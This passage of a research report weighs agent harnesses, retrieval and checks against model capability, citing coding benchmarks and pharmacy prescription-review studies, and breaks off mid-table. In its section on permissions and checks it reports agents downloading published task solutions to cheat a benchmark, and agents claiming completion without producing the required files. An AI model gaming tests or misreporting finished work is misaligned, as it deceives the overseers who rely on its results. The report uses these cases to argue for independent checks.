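### Repairing programs and writing them from scratch

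Software agents allow a broader test, because researchers can run the same model in different harnesses. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) began with public results on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix reported bugs in real software. The table shows how many percentage points three more elaborate harnesses gained over mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness that lets the model type commands and little else. The figures in brackets, calculated from these results, show the share of mini-SWE-agent's failures that each harness removed.

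| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 4 Sonnet | Claude 4 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved with mini-SWE-agent | 52.8% | 64.9% | 67.6% |
| Gain with SWE-agent | 9.6 (20%) | 4.1 (12%) | Not listed |
| Gain with OpenHands | 13.6 (29%) | 5.5 (16%) | Not listed |
| Gain with "Tools" | 10.4 (22%) | 7.5 (21%) | 5.6 (17%) |

With OpenHands, the older Sonnet solved 66.4% of the tasks, slightly more than the newer one did with the minimal harness, so application design made up for a model generation. All three gains, measured in percentage points, shrank as the model improved. But a better model leaves fewer failures to remove, and the "Tools" harness removed about a fifth of them with either Sonnet. For a builder who wants very few failures, the share of failures removed matters more than the gain in percentage points, and a harness that always removed a fifth of them would stay useful however good the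 model became.

Hu and colleagues then ran ten models, five from the Qwen family and five from DeepSeek, in mini-SWE-agent and in OpenCode, a full commercial-style harness with tools for searching and editing files. On 300 repair tasks from the harder SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode's lead fell from about 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.67 with the strongest. But among the DeepSeek models, OpenCode hardly helped the weakest, helped the middle ones more, and made almost no difference to the strongest (34.3% against 33.7%). A model may need some ability before it can use a complicated harness.

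The result was different on open-ended work. On ProgramBench, where an agent has to write a whole program that behaves like an existing one, only the newest models consistently did better with OpenCode. GitTaskBench, a set of varied tasks that involve other people's code, gave a similar result. Harness and capability were therefore complements on these tasks, although they had been substitutes on repairs. Hu and colleagues suggest that repairs follow a fairly fixed routine, which developers may also have trained their models on. Typing a standard medication direction is also routine, so a pharmacy might expect harness and capability to be substitutes there too.

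To find out which parts of a harness matter, Hu and colleagues added components to mini-SWE-agent one at a time and ran all 200 ProgramBench tasks with the strongest model of each family.

| Added component | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for reading, writing and finding files | +4.57 | +3.54 |
| Helpers with jobs specific to this test | +5.91 | +4.46 |
| Shortening of the conversation history | −4.86 | −3.85 |
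| All components together | +7.37 | +6.21 |

The helpers are separate model calls with their own instructions. The useful ones studied the existing program, compared its behaviour with the new program's and reviewed the result. Helpers with general roles, such as "architecture design", lowered both models' scores. Task lists and instructions that the agent could load when needed helped less. Shortening the history cut the text sent to the model by 54% for Qwen and 77% for DeepSeek, but it probably also deleted requirements that the agent needed later. Anchan and Sen measured similar losses in handoffs.

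The full harness also kept the agent from trying out the existing program too much or too little. On one task, the agent tried the program 133 times with the minimal harness, and the copy it wrote passed 25% of the tests. With the full harness, it tried the program 43 times and its copy passed 68%. On another task, the full harness raised the number of trials before the agent started writing from three to 45, and the share of tests passed from 62% to 75%.

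### When the strongest model gains most

Before collecting data, Starace (2026) predicted in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* that more capable models would depend less on their harness. The study ran five models with three harnesses on the two easier levels of GAIA, the benchmark of web and file questions that Rabanser and colleagues used. One harness let the model alternate between reasoning and using tools. The other two made it plan first, and one of them also had it rate its own progress. The table gives the percentage-point difference between the best and worst harness for each Anthropic model.

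| | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 25 | 13 | 3 |
| Level 2 | 26 | 22 | 28 |

The prediction held on the easier questions. On the harder ones, Opus, the most capable of the three models, gained the most, rising from 56% to 84%. Not every strong model showed this effect. GPT-5.5's results varied by only 4 points at the first level and 6 at the second.

The 28-point difference is probably too high. It excludes attempts affected by a software fault, which occurred mostly in the planning harnesses, and counting those attempts as failures reduces it to 14 points. The harness without planning also had a different web tool and no text editor. Starace ran every model with its reasoning mode off to save money. A planning harness is likely to help more when the model can't reason at length on its own, so the gap might be smaller in normal use.

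*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested 66 combinations of newer models, harnesses and benchmarks. The results suggest that the effect of a harness often depends little on how capable the model is. The table shows how many of 63 hard command-line tasks two leading models completed.

| | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | PI | openJiuwen | Developer's own harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
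| Claude Opus 5 | 36 | 22 | 19 | 26 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 31 | 33 | 38 | 34 | 35 |

Claude was ahead in OpenHands, but GPT completed twice as many tasks as Claude in PI, a very simple harness. Neither model did best in its developer's own harness. Some results depended on how well the harness handled a model's habits. PI sets no time limit on commands, so a command that hangs can block the run, but GPT usually set its own limits. OpenHands stops a run when the agent repeats a failing action. This ended 48 runs of another model, Kimi K3, which kept leaving out a required part of an editing command.

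Differences of a few tasks may also be chance. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three harnesses and then repeated runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, switching harness typically changed the outcome of 13% of the tasks, and so did running the same harness again. They also cite an experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues in which ten identical runs differed by up to 6 points. Given this variation between identical runs, OpenCode's shrinking lead with the Qwen models is weak evidence.

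With more tasks, most differences between harnesses on the same model turned out to be under 5 points. But OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points with one Qwen model, whose responses it cut off at a length limit, and led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks with a DeepSeek model. Results outside programming are similar. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) compares a harness built for accounting with a plain loop on 160 tasks. Of eight models, only Grok-4.5 clearly did better with the accounting harness, by 7.5 points.

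Even a difference of 2 points can matter when a model rarely fails. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 95.1% of 391 tasks in Claude Code and 93.1% in mini-SWE-agent, so it failed 19 tasks rather than 27, or about 30% fewer. If the difference is real, which is uncertain with so few failures, Claude Code removed as large a share of this very strong model's failures as OpenHands did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### Models that fit on a home computer

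The choice of harness makes the largest difference with the smallest models. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, compared five harnesses on 18 tasks that required the agent to produce files, using models with 0.75, 1.9, 3.7 and 4.7 billion parameters. A program scored the files from 0 to 1. Mingbird, which Wang and Huang built for small models, had the highest average at every size. Its smallest lead was 0.075, over the best competitor at 4.7 billion parameters, and its largest was 0.819, over the weakest harness.

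Wang and Huang had expected most of the benefit to come from Mingbird's completion checks, which reject a model's claim to be finished if, for example, a file is missing. Their earlier paper, *Mingbird* (2026), put the value of these checks at 0.152. In the newer test, switching them off made no statistically clear difference at any model size. A much simpler rule, which blocks repeated actions, mattered far more. Without it, the smallest model's average score fell by 0.411, and the agent left no file on eight of the 18 tasks. Stronger models seldom need this rule. When Li and colleagues examined 192 responses to errors, mostly by much larger models, they found only 11 repetitions, seven of them in a single run.

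The study can't settle whether harnesses matter less as small models grow. One competing harness did so badly with every model that its low scores distort the trend. At the top, Mingbird and another harness both got perfect scores on eight tasks, so the scores couldn't show any difference between them. The 3.7-billion-parameter model also comes from a different family than the other three.

### What a model can learn from its harness

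The Medprompt example suggests that training can teach a model to do what its harness did. Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) studied when this works in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*. They ran a model in a harness, recorded the whole process, and trained a second model on the records. The second model then had to solve the task without the harness.

When the harness carried out a search, a second model of the same size never caught up on sequences of nested brackets or on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, even with more records or longer training. Using a larger second model, a longer written chain of reasoning, or a simpler harness did help. For instance, a same-sized model could learn a harness that only deletes the last few symbols after an error and tries again, at least on problems like those it had trained on.

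Gai and colleagues explain this with a route-finding problem. Suppose N points are joined by one-way arrows, and the task is to decide whether any route leads from one given point to another. The harness calls the model only for a simple lookup of whether an arrow joins two particular points. Ordinary code records which points have been reached and picks the next ones to check, finishing after at most N² calls.

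Without the harness, a model has to decide from the whole map. A language model passes its input through a fixed number of layers, which limits what it can compute in one pass to a class of problems called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve. A little written reasoning doesn't change this. If the input has length n, the reasoning has c·log₂(n) tokens and there are V possible tokens, the number of possible reasoning texts is

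V^(c·log₂ n) = n^(c·log₂ V)

The number of possible texts grows only as a power of n, so a circuit of moderate size could check them all at once. Route-finding is among the hardest problems in another class, NL, and most specialists believe that some problems in NL lie outside TC⁰. If they are right, no model of this kind can solve every route-finding problem with so little reasoning, but the harness can solve them all with a model that only looks up arrows.

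The theorem concerns the hardest cases of a problem that can grow without limit, so it doesn't rule out a model that handles every case a particular pharmacy meets. It also doesn't apply to long reasoning, which models like o1-preview added.

The same pattern appeared in competition mathematics. A harness that combined a tree of 85 calls to a 1.7-billion-parameter model solved 43.6% of the problems, while a single call solved about 31%. After training on records of such runs, the same model levelled off near 36% without the harness. A 4-billion-parameter model trained the same way matched the harness without using it, so scale and application design were substitutes in this case.

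MEDIC follows a short, fixed procedure to put the parts of a direction in order, so a model should be able to learn it. T5 apparently did, since it made fewer near-misses than MEDIC on the prescriptions that MEDIC answered.

### Harnesses that stronger models write

Stronger models can also take over the design work. In the experiment by Qian and colleagues, strong models wrote harnesses for weaker ones, and the results depended on both which model wrote the harness and which model used it. The table gives average scores for two models that used these harnesses.

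| | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No harness | 0.488 | 0.761 |
| Harnesses written by five models, average | 0.750 | 0.871 |
| Harness designed by people | 0.939 | 0.941 |

The weaker model gained more than twice as much from the model-written harnesses as the stronger one, but they cut each model's errors by a similar share (51% and 46%). With the human-designed harness, the two models performed equally well, so design made up for a 27-point gap.

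The model-written harnesses lowered the stronger model's average on two of the four tests, from 0.82 to 0.77 on one and from 0.98 to 0.96 on the other. The model already did well on both tests without them. Gowda saw a similar effect when a program overrode a strong model's correct choices. A pharmacy that upgrades its model should therefore test whether its old rules still help.

Stronger models wrote better harnesses. Harnesses written by GPT-5.5 raised GPT-5.4-mini's score to 0.875 on average, while those that GPT-5.4-mini wrote for itself raised it to 0.681. The larger GPT-5.4 scored only 0.619 without a harness, so the gain did not come only from using a stronger model to write the harness. The harnesses that relied on ordinary code were the least predictable, because one logical error in a rule could change the score by tens of points. If these results carry over to other work, stronger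 models will reduce the work of application design more than they remove the need for it, and people will still have to test the code.

### Facts, permissions and independent checks

Most of the design in these experiments compensates for things the model does badly, such as planning, remembering what it has tried or keeping to a format. Better models have taken over much of this work, though not steadily and not on every task. Other parts of a system supply things that a model cannot produce by reasoning.

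The simplest reason a stronger model still needs application design is that it lacks some of the facts its task requires. It may know more common facts, but it can't know that a patient reported an allergy this morning unless the application supplies that information. In the route-finding theorem, the model has the complete map even without a harness, whereas a pharmacy model without a catalogue or a patient record lacks information it needs. The harness studies hardly test this difference, because they mostly give every system the same information. The evidence comes from studies that vary the information, such as Amazon's small test with catalogue entries and the meta-analysis study, where even the strongest model did better with the source abstracts.

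Permissions govern what a system may do, which is separate from what it can do. In Liu and Han's early runs, agents had web access, and those using DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published solution to the task in 71% of trials. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked the network for all later ones. A stronger model might need such shortcuts less, but it would also be better at finding them. This is one observation of cheating on a test, and none of these studies measures how often agents exceed their authority in ordinary work.

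The evidence for independent checks is stronger. Li and colleagues found that many of the remaining failures happened at the end, when an agent took its own test as proof that it had finished. In Wang and Huang's five-harness comparison, 127 of 357 runs left none of the required files, and 85 of those ended as if nothing had gone wrong. A program that looks for the files would catch all of these cases, whatever the model reports.

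A check can detect a failure that the model is then unable to repair. The benchmark gives no credit for detecting it, but a pharmacy could pass the case to a technician. Mingbird's completion checks could therefore be useful in a pharmacy even though they hardly changed its average score. The benchmark also gives no credit for stopping, so the OpenHands rule that stops an agent after repeated errors looks like a weakness. In the study by Li and colleagues, the rule ended 55 runs, only one of which scored above zero, but stopping might have been the right decision if those runs had been processing prescriptions.

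These benchmarks are also too small to detect rare failures. Liu and Han calculate that 445 tasks are enough to detect a difference of about 5 percentage points four times out of five. A guardrail that cut serious errors from ten to one in every 10,000 prescriptions would change the success rate by only 0.09 points.

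## What have later pharmacy studies shown?

Pharmacy studies since MEDIC have mostly examined reviewing prescriptions (judging whether a drug and its dose suit the patient) rather than typing directions. Some newer studies also gave the same kind of case to pharmacists with and without a model, so they measure what pharmacists and models add to each other.

### Leaflet text matched by drug code

*Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest test of a single design choice. The team ran Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on a Shanghai hospital's own server so that patients' data never left its network.

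The system uses a database of 583 entries drawn from package leaflets, which are the legally binding reference for medicines in China. Each entry has five fields: the conditions the drug treats, its dosage, its contraindications, its interactions, and precautions for particular groups of patients. When a prescription arrives, software looks up each drug's code and copies the matching fields into the prompt. An ordinary retrieval system looks for passages similar in meaning to the query and can fetch the wrong drug's entry. This software requires an exact code match and passes any drug without one to a pharmacist. All the drugs in the test had entries, but the database covers only part of the hospital's range.

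The model reviewed the same 213 prescriptions with and without the leaflet text. Two senior pharmacists then checked its reviews for hallucinations, meaning statements that contradicted the leaflet or established clinical guidance.

| | Without leaflet text | With leaflet text |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions with a hallucination | 42 (19.7%) | 10 (4.7%) |
| Errors about drug interactions | 16 | 8 |
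| Errors about dosing and other matters | 26 | 2 |

Both runs used the same model, so the improvement came from application design alone. Interaction errors fell by half, while the other types of error almost disappeared. A drug's maximum dose is listed in its own leaflet, but an interaction involves at least two drugs, and most of the remaining interaction errors occurred in prescriptions for three or more. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model goes beyond the text when the leaflets of several drugs overlap.

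The measure somewhat favours including the leaflet text in the prompt, because the pharmacists judged the model's answers partly against the same leaflets. They also examined only the problems the model raised, so they did not count false statements it made in support of prescriptions it approved. Liu and colleagues did not test a larger model without the leaflets, so the study can't show how much larger a model would have to be to match the benefit of the lookup.

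### Pharmacist, system and both together

The hospital reviews a random 0.1% of its outpatient prescriptions after the fact, as quality control. For the main experiment, two pharmacists with one to two years' experience each reviewed about half of the 213 sampled prescriptions alone and the other half with the system's alerts, two weeks apart. Each prescription was therefore reviewed once by one pharmacist alone and once by the other with alerts. Two supervising pharmacists who had seen none of the results decided that 62 prescriptions were faulty. The drug didn't fit the diagnosis in 51, the dose was wrong in 11, and a treatment was duplicated in five (some had more than one fault).

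| | Pharmacist alone | System alone | Pharmacist with system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: faulty prescriptions caught, of 62 | 34 (55%) | 62 (100%) | 61 (98%) |
| Specificity: sound prescriptions passed, of 151 | 142 (94%) | 136 (90%) | 146 (97%) |

The system was much better than the pharmacists at finding faults and slightly worse at not flagging sound prescriptions. Together they did well on both. The pharmacists dismissed 11 of the system's 77 alerts. Ten of these were false alarms and one was a real fault, the only one they missed. They accepted five other false alarms, but the experts later decided that three of those were real faults. Reviews took 1.12 minutes on average with the system and 2.33 without it, not counting the 15 to 30 seconds the model ran beforehand.

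With the system, the pharmacists objected to 66 prescriptions, all of which it had flagged. Alone, they had also objected to nine sound prescriptions, so they could raise doubts without an alert. Perhaps the leaflet text reassured them when they used the system, or perhaps they stopped looking where there was no alert. Because the system found all 62 faults, this made no difference here, and the experiment can't show whether the pharmacists would have caught a fault that the system missed.

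The sample contained no clinically significant interactions and no confirmed contraindications. The perfect sensitivity was therefore tested only on faults that can usually be settled with a single leaflet and a diagnosis, and not in the area where the model still hallucinated most. Even for these faults, detecting 62 out of 62 is compatible with a true sensitivity of 94%. More experienced pharmacists would probably have gained less from the system.

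False alarms would matter more in a pharmacy with fewer errors. In this sample, 29% of the prescriptions were faulty and 80% of the alerts were correct. Liu and colleagues calculate that if 5% of prescriptions were faulty, about 35% of the alerts would be correct. If 1% were faulty, the same calculation gives about 9%, or roughly ten false alarms for every real one. A pharmacist who sees that many false alarms may start to dismiss every alert.

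### The right problem but the wrong remedy

In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) tested a much broader task than matching a drug with a diagnosis. They gave gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI with about 120 billion parameters, the coded health records of 277 patients in north-west England. The model had to find every medication problem that needed action and recommend what to do about it. It had no drug reference and only one attempt. An experienced clinician graded the answers.

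| | Patients |
|---|---|
| Had a problem, according to the clinician | 206 |
| Model reported a problem | 206 |
| Model got all the problems right | 121 |
| Model also got the remedy right | 71 |

The model thus had a sensitivity of 100% for detecting a problem. It also correctly found no problem in 59 of the 71 patients who had none. Adding these 59 to the 71 complete successes in the table gives 130 of 277 patients, or 46.9%. Among the patients who needed a change, the model succeeded completely in only 34%.

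The researchers sorted the 178 failures into five groups. Most did not come from a lack of knowledge about drugs.

| Failure | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acting without enough information | 51 | Withholding methotrexate because of an interaction, without asking the specialist |
| Following a guideline that didn't suit the patient | 49 | Restarting four heart medicines for a frail woman of 80 |
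| Misunderstanding how British care works | 30 | Stopping one of two ramipril tablets as a duplicate |
| Choosing an unsafe route to the right goal | 23 | Stopping amitriptyline at once instead of reducing it gradually |
| Getting facts wrong | 25 | Giving three different wrong accounts of what a heart medicine contains |

In the methotrexate case, the model identified the interaction but did not account for the risk that the patient's serious illness might return without the drug. Leaflet text would probably have prevented the errors about the heart medicine's contents, but it would not have included guidance on weighing the methotrexate patient's risks against each other.

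The ramipril case shows that an instruction in the prompt may not prevent an error. The patient took a 2.5 mg and a 1.25 mg tablet because no single tablet contains the intended 3.75 mg. The prompt stated that doctors often combine prescriptions in this way, but the model still recommended stopping one. A program with a list of tablet strengths could have added the two doses and identified the combination.

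Normand and colleagues conclude that larger knowledge bases and better retrieval will not fix the main failures. Their conclusion is convincing for text about drugs but less so for information about patients. The records contained no free-text notes, and the model couldn't ask for more information. The prompt also demanded a specific action and ruled out referrals that didn't say what should happen next, which the researchers admit may have made the model overconfident. The clinician saw the same incomplete records and often judged that the right step was to get more information. Allowing the same model to give that answer might have avoided many of the 51 failures in the first group.

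The study also has some evidence on scale and medical training. On an automatic score from 0 to 1, gpt-oss-120b got 0.459 and gpt-oss-20b, a smaller model in the same family, got 0.334, or 27% less. (The paper reports a 37.4% decrease, but that figure is the difference divided by the smaller model's score.) Medical training raised the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model's score from 0.196 to 0.239, still well below the smaller, general-purpose gpt-oss-20b. When gpt-oss-120b reasoned for longer, its score fell slightly, to 0.435. All these comparisons favour gpt-oss-120b, because that model compiled the answer key from the clinician's comments on its own answers.

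The reported sensitivity of 100% is probably too high as well. The clinician saw the model's answer before giving a verdict and may have followed it. When the researchers reran the model, it again flagged 96.4% of the patients it had flagged the first time, but again cleared only 62.9% of those it had cleared. From these rates they calculate that a new run would match the clinician's verdicts for about 88% of patients, compared with 95.7% for the run the clinician saw.

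A clinician estimated that about 92% of the failures would have caused no harm or only mild harm if someone had followed the advice unchecked. One failure, a recommendation to immediately stop the verapamil that a patient needed to control their heart rate, could have caused severe harm. The sample of 277 patients is too small to reliably estimate how often severe errors would occur in practice.

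### Pharmacists and a model in 16 specialties

Working with a model doesn't always help pharmacists as much as it did in Shanghai. Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, gave six pharmacists in Singapore fictional cases with a median of 13 medication orders each. The 40 cases covered 16 specialties and contained 91 errors, based on real errors in the hospital's records. An answer counted as right only if it named the drug and the problem, proposed an acceptable remedy and put the patient at no significant risk.

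The pharmacists correctly identified 46% of the errors alone and 61% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the model alone identified 51%. For errors that could cause serious harm, Claude alone caught 52%. The pharmacists working with Claude caught 66%, about one and a half times as many as they caught alone. The overall difference between the three arrangements was not statistically significant (p = 0.38), although Liu and colleagues cite this study as showing that pharmacists with Claude detected errors significantly better.

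For dosing errors, the pharmacists did worse with the model, getting 43% right compared with 52% alone. This may be chance, or Claude may have based its dosing advice on its general training rather than the hospital's guidelines, and the pharmacists may have followed it even though they had the guidelines available. In Shanghai, where the system based its alerts on leaflet text, the pharmacists caught all 11 dosing errors with its help and only five without it. The studies differ too much for a firm comparison, but together they suggest that a human check works better when the model's answer comes with the text that supports it.

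Ong and colleagues tried retrieval from the hospital's guidelines and drug monographs. It improved four of the five models they tested, but accuracy fell from 51% to 49% for Claude, the best model, so they used Claude without it. Their software searched for up to 50 passages at a time, and they suspect that irrelevant or conflicting text interfered. Without retrieval, the weakest model, Gemini Flash, got only 16% of the errors right, so the choice of model mattered a great deal on these complicated cases.

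### Products that doctors already use

Retrieval doesn't guarantee a safe answer in commercial products either. OpenEvidence is a free search engine for doctors that takes its answers from peer-reviewed journals and labels the strength of the evidence (Fortune, 2026). When Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison asked it about drug treatment, it recommended a dangerously high dose of a heart medicine. Asked about managing miscarriage, it summarised research that did not apply to the question (UW–Madison School of Pharmacy, *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool*, 2026).

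The second error is harder to notice because the sources are real, so a doctor who checks only that a cited paper exists would miss it. WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026), a post on a Wisconsin medical librarians' blog, points out that research has largely overlooked mistakes in how such tools summarise their sources.

A few specific questions can show that a tool makes such errors, but not how often. Other evidence is scarce. In July 2026, Pharmacy Times (2026) found only two studies of the accuracy of OpenEvidence's drug information.

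On the day the university publicised its results, Bruce (2026), in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*, reported that the company's new Darwin model had answered every question correctly on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The Wisconsin paper was out by June, so it concerns an earlier version. Darwin may do better on doses, but its exam score is not evidence that it does. A doctor who asks for a dose needs the tool to find the right source and read it correctly, and MedQA doesn't test that.

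In October, Doximity, a professional network for American doctors that also sells an AI assistant, introduced DoseCheck, a tool for verifying doses. *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously* (Hughes, 2026) reports the company's finding that DoseCheck outperformed general models, some of whose errors were dangerous. A vendor testing its own product picks the questions and decides how to prompt its rivals, and a general model given no drug reference has the same disadvantage as Claude 2.1 had at Amazon. Doximity also has a commercial reason to publish such results, because clinical reliability is a major part of how it competes, according to *Doximity expands clinical AI footprint to more than 190 health systems* (Landi, 2026).

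Outside researchers built another test, NOHARM, which measures how often AI advice could harm patients in 1,100 scenarios. Doximity reports that its assistant scored better on it than OpenEvidence, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, and that specialised medical systems consistently beat general ones. If so, the leading general models of mid-2026 had not yet made specialised products redundant. The result doesn't show why the specialised systems did better, since they can differ from general models in training, sources and rules at once.

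### The pharmacist as a checker

A builder who relies on a pharmacist's review needs to know how many errors it catches, but the best figures come from doctors' clinics, not pharmacies. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* examines a model that gave advice inside the patient records of 16 Kenyan clinics. Physicians who reviewed 1,469 visits found actively harmful advice in 115 of them, and 67 of these recommendations ended up in the final notes, so clinicians had stopped fewer than half. The tool also helped clinicians completely remove a risk from their own first notes in 118 visits.

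Human checkers can also reject good advice. In a randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, experts reviewed 1,000 of a model's most urgent alerts and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed only 19.5%, and the experts considered 72% of the clinicians' decisions unjustified. The trial found no evidence that the system changed prescribing of antibiotics or malaria drugs. Better advice from a larger model would do little to help patients in such a clinic unless clinicians acted on it.

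A simple calculation shows what overreliance can do. Suppose a system catches a share c of all errors and the pharmacist confirms every correct alert. If the pharmacist also catches a share r of the errors that come without an alert, the pair misses

(1 − c)(1 − r)

of all errors. Take 10,000 prescriptions with 200 errors and a system that catches 90% of them.

| | Errors missed by a novice who catches 55% alone | Errors missed by an expert who catches 95% alone |
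|---|---|---|
| Alone | 90 | 10 |
| With the system, reading everything as carefully as before | 9 | 1 |
| With the system, reading only the prescriptions with alerts | 20 | 20 |

The system helps a novice even if the novice relies on it completely, but an expert who does the same misses twice as many errors as when working alone. To do as well as they do alone, an expert would have to catch at least half of the errors that the system doesn't flag.

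The Shanghai experiment couldn't provide a figure for r, because the system left no faults for the pharmacists to find. Liu and colleagues warn that busy pharmacists may neglect prescriptions that have no alert, and recommend regular audits of those prescriptions.

Mark DasGupta, a director of the Pharmacists' Defence Association, warned at a trade show in Birmingham in October that pharmacists risk becoming "liability sinks" while regulation of AI is in its infancy (Bone, 2026, *Pharmacists could become AI 'liability sinks', warns Pharmacists' Defence Association*). A liability sink is a person who takes the blame for a system's mistakes, whether or not they had a fair chance to prevent them.

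The warning is about who is liable for an error, but it also matters for reliability. A company that can blame the pharmacist has less reason to improve its model or its rules. Making pharmacists legally responsible also doesn't help them catch more errors. Like any checker, a pharmacist helps most by using information that the model lacked, and a minute per prescription leaves little time to find it.

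### Narrow and open tasks

The new studies agree fairly well on which pharmacy tasks suit a language model. Kim, Oh and Jeong (2026), in *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, reviewed 83 studies of drug safety and found that models performed more consistently on narrow extraction and classification than on open-ended reasoning. Models often found most of the real drug interactions but also reported many that weren't in the reference. The table arranges tasks from narrow to open-ended.

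| Task | What settles the answer | Result for a model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a drug against its leaflet (Liu and colleagues) | The leaflet and the diagnosis | Caught all 62 faulty prescriptions, with 15 false alarms |
| Finding errors in complex hospital cases (Ong and colleagues) | Case notes, guidelines and judgement | 51% of errors right |
| Reviewing all of a patient's medicines (Normand and colleagues) | The whole record, the patient's aims and local practice | 46.9% of patients completely right |

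Writing a whole treatment plan is an even more open-ended task. *Large language models management of complex medication regimens* (2025) describes a test in which four models from 2023 chose all the medicines for patients in intensive care. Seven specialist pharmacists rated each plan, and the share of ratings that identified life-threatening advice ranged from 16% for GPT-4 to 57% for Claude 2. Those models are long out of date, so the figures are better evidence of the task's difficulty than of current risks.

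The studies used different models and different standards, so the order of the results in the table doesn't prove that more open-ended questions cause more errors. The English study is better evidence because the model and the patients stayed the same while the question changed. Among the 206 patients with a problem, the model recognised that there was one in every case, correctly identified what was wrong in 59% and got both the problem and the remedy right in 34%. Each successive question depended on more facts about the patient, and its answer was harder to check.

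Fine-tuning may help models detect complex medication errors. *Benchmarking Large Language Models Against Pharmacists in Prescription Review Tasks* (2025) compares 18 general models with pharmacists and reports that a model got better at detecting these errors after being fine-tuned for prescription review. But reliable labels are hard to get for open tasks. In the English records, doctors changed patients' medicines within three months about equally often whether a past review had reported a problem (30.8%) or not (30.2%). The researchers therefore couldn't use past reviews as an answer key and had to ask a clinician to judge every case.

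A pharmacy can also turn parts of an open task into narrow ones. Checking advice against a list of drugs that patients must stop gradually would catch the advice to stop taking amitriptyline at once, whoever gave it. The pharmacy still needs someone who can talk to a frail woman of 80 and her doctor about whether she should go back on four heart medicines, because no list can settle that.

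## How could a builder measure the trade-off in one application?

Results from one application often don't carry over to another. In *RA-DIT* (2023), retrieval helped smaller models most, and a 7-billion-parameter model with retrieved text beat a 65-billion-parameter model without it on several tasks. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) reports the opposite pattern, with a 7-billion-parameter model gaining more from retrieval than a 3-billion-parameter one. To find out which pattern applies to its work, a pharmacy has to test combinations of model size and retrieval on its own prescriptions.

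### Eight systems on the same prescriptions

Suppose a pharmacy wants a system that turns a prescriber's wording into a standard direction. It fine-tunes a small and a large model on each of two training sets of equal size, one of past directions as technicians left them and one that specialists have corrected. It then runs each fine-tuned model in two pipelines, one that passes on the model's answer unchanged and one that first checks it against the drug catalogue. Testing every combination, which statisticians call a factorial experiment, requires 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 systems. Unlike Amazon's three systems, which differed in several factors at once, these include pairs that differ only in the model, only in the data or only in the checks.

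The average effect of the checks is the difference in average performance between the four systems that have them and the four that don't. The pharmacy can also work out this effect separately for each model. If the effect differs between the two models, the model and the checks interact.

All eight systems should process the same prescriptions, because cases usually differ in difficulty much more than systems differ in quality. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports that, on a programming benchmark with three models and three harnesses, the task explained 32% of the variance in success, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%.

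Running only some of the combinations saves money but can leave the trade-off unmeasured. In *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, Sengupta (2026) tested five changes to the design and training of a small language model with 16 of the 32 possible combinations. A balanced selection of that size can separate the effect of each change from the interaction of each pair, as long as interactions among three or more changes are small. With three factors, a balanced half is only four systems, which is too few for the pharmacy to separate the effect of the checks from the interaction between model and data.

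Testing each change by itself is also risky. One of Sengupta's changes lowered the model's loss by 0.019 when it was the only change but made almost no difference on average across the 16 combinations.

The result also depends on which versions the pharmacy compares. On questions about financial documents, *Natural Language Query to Configuration for Retrieval Agents* (2026) reports a 38-point range in accuracy from changing the pipeline around one small model, and a 17-point range from changing the model. But the comparison of models left out retrieval, and a narrower choice of pipelines could have made the range from pipelines the smaller one. The pharmacy should therefore compare versions it might use.

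### Equal coverage and weighted errors

The four systems with checks will decline some prescriptions, so the pharmacy has to compare all eight at the same coverage, meaning the share of prescriptions answered. If the checks stop up to 20% of prescriptions, each system also declines its least confident answers until it has declined 20% in total. A fixed rule gives an error rate at only one level of coverage. For a system with an adjustable confidence threshold, Zhang and colleagues note that one can plot the error rate at every level and use the area under the curve as a summary.

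Differences in coverage, the share of tasks that end with an answer, can dominate a comparison between harnesses. In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) ran five models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks. On calculations and questions about patients' histories, coverage for the same model differed between harnesses by up to 54 percentage points. On the questions that every harness answered, scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points. Across all the tasks, the interaction between model and harness explained 12% of the variance in average scores, as much as the harness itself, so the best harness for one model could be a poor choice for another.

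A pharmacist who doesn't know which system wrote each answer then grades the errors. The weights might be 1 for leaving out "for pain", 10 for a wrong time of day and 100 for a daily dose of methotrexate. The pharmacy should set these weights before anyone sees the results, since different weights can change which system scores better.

Technicians type the prescriptions that each system declines, and their errors and working time count against that system. This step is needed even when two systems decline the same share of prescriptions, because one may decline easy cases while the other declines cases that technicians also get wrong.

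### Substitutes or complements?

Suppose the small model without checks gets 8% of prescriptions wrong. Using the large model instead brings this down to 4%, and so does adding checks to the small model. The table shows three possible results of doing both.

| Error rate with both | Share of the large model's errors that checks remove | Proportional scale | Percentage points |
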